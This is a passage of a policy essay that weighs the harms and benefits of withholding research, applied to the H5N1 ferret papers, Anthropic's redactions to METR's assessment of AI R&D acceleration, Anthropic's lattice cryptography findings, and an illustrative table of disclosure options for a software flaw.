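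The last exception sets a threshold for gravity, whereas the courts have tended to set one for probability. It would probably leave most descriptions of software flaws protected and allow limits on instructions for making a pandemic virus. That division seems sensible but incomplete, because a paper could concern an extraordinarily serious harm and add almost nothing to its probability. Someone would still have to estimate P for papers that fall within the exception.

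### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

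The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to share the missing details with researchers who needed them. In January 2012 flu scientists paused this kind of experiment.

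The following month, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The US board met again at the end of March, read revised versions and heard new evidence. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

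The board had changed its view of both sides of Hand's test. It now thought the papers wouldn't immediately enable anyone to misuse the work. Fouchier explained, for example, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air survived, although many people had assumed they died. The board also gave more weight to the benefits, because health officials monitoring bird flu could use the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a workable way to share the details selectively, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information laws, so the redactions would have kept the details from defenders as well. This made B much larger than the board had first expected.

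The reversal looks reasonable given the evidence the board had, but the second vote was close. Six members who had read the same papers still thought one of them was too dangerous to publish in full.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic worried about other AI companies reading METR's November assessment. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report.

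Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR that this information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the missing material as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

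The feared harm is that rivals would build dangerous models sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. L could be very large, and P isn't obviously zero, because a rival that knew which bottlenecks mattered could assign its researchers to them. But Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much time a rival would save. It has another reason for secrecy, since the same information is commercially valuable, but its lost commercial advantage is a private loss and shouldn't count towards L.

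The burden of leaving out the evidence is easier to see. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Progress that took two years at the earlier rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, and eight months at 3 times. A government deciding how quickly to prepare would want to know which is closer, but outsiders can't use the missing evidence to find out. The evidence may also bear on whether Anthropic kept to its own safety policy. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

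Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this kind of problem in September. She argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if the alternative was no report. He suggested that Congress see the full version.

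A committee of the British Parliament has already asked for it. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter from Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

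Byrne has the better argument under the necessity part of Hand's test. A confidential copy would add little to P unless somebody leaked it, and it would let elected politicians and their advisers judge whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic already accepts the principle of sharing sensitive information privately. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators private access because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic could argue that a committee is more likely to leak than METR, but White doesn't argue this in the letter.

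### Lattices and the cryptography in use

Anthropic published much more of its work on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data even from future quantum computers. On 16 November it gave its results to several outside cryptographers, and it published them two weeks later. The cryptographers published their own view the same day, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

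The main result is a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems related to those behind two US encryption standards. The attack improves relative to earlier ones as the problems get larger, but at the sizes people use, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already need far more than anyone can perform. It would also need a large quantum computer. For now, publication therefore adds almost nothing to the chance that someone breaks the standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) also reported that reviewers thought current data was safe.

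Withholding the result would have imposed a burden, because organisations are now choosing which systems to rely on for many years, and the findings give them a reason to prefer some over others. CIRG recommended using the standards' highest practical security levels, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and making systems easy to replace. It also expects researchers to improve the attack, so P could rise, but defenders who know about the weakness can watch for improvements. Publishing was probably right, and the two weeks of private review added very little to the burden.

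A harder case arose the same week. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency said the lattice work was separate from some unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that technology companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in calling for a fast move. The methods behind this advice have not been made public.

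If the discoveries are serious, that may be the best compromise. Replacing cryptography takes years, and attackers could use a published method throughout that time. Even then, the switch wouldn't protect old messages that somebody had already copied. But without the details, a bank deciding how much to spend on switching early can't tell how urgent the problem is, and outside cryptographers can't look for mistakes. Officials could partly address both problems by showing the discoveries to an independent panel and letting it publish a judgement, as CIRG did for the lattice results.

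### From publishing to withholding

An author can go through the choices below one step at a time, as a government can with restrictions on weights, starting with full publication. Suppose that a laboratory finds a flaw in widely used software that criminals could exploit to do $5 billion of damage. These figures are illustrative:

| Choice | Chance of the attack | Expected harm | Value lost | Total loss |
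|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 4% | $200 million | None | $200 million |
| Publish after a fix | 0.4% | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Publish the conclusion without the method | 2.2% | $110 million | $30 million | $140 million |
| Share privately with the software's maker | 0.6% | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million |
| Withhold | 2% | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |

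Withholding does badly because criminals may find the flaw themselves while nobody is repairing it. P is the change in the chance of an attack compared with withholding. Publishing at once raises that chance by 2 percentage points, while publishing after a fix lowers it by 1.6 points. With a dangerous virus, there may be no fix to wait for, and criminals are less likely to make the same discovery on their own, so sharing privately or withholding would look much better.

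Full publication lets outsiders check everything the author claims right away. If the author waits for a fix, the checking comes later, and in the meantime outsiders can't tell whether the wait is necessary. A deadline helps by limiting the wait. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Publishing a conclusion without its method does much more harm, because readers can't repeat the work and a mistake could survive for years. The author can limit this harm by listing what is missing, as METR did, so that readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. For some mathematical results, cryptographers can prove that they have a working method without revealing it.

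If the author shares the work privately, a few people can check it properly, but everyone else has to trust those reviewers. The author usually chooses them and can refuse them access next time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It would be better if someone other than the author chose at least some of the reviewers.

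Withholding everything is the most burdensome option, because outsiders may not know there is anything to check. An author who does this should still ask someone independent whether the danger is real, since a company could otherwise hide an embarrassing test result by calling it dangerous.

An author who starts with a more restrictive choice can publish more later, but needs a reason to revisit the decision, such as a fixed review date or a rival publishing the same result. In the letter, White promises only that Anthropic will "continue to assess" its trade-off, and gives no date.
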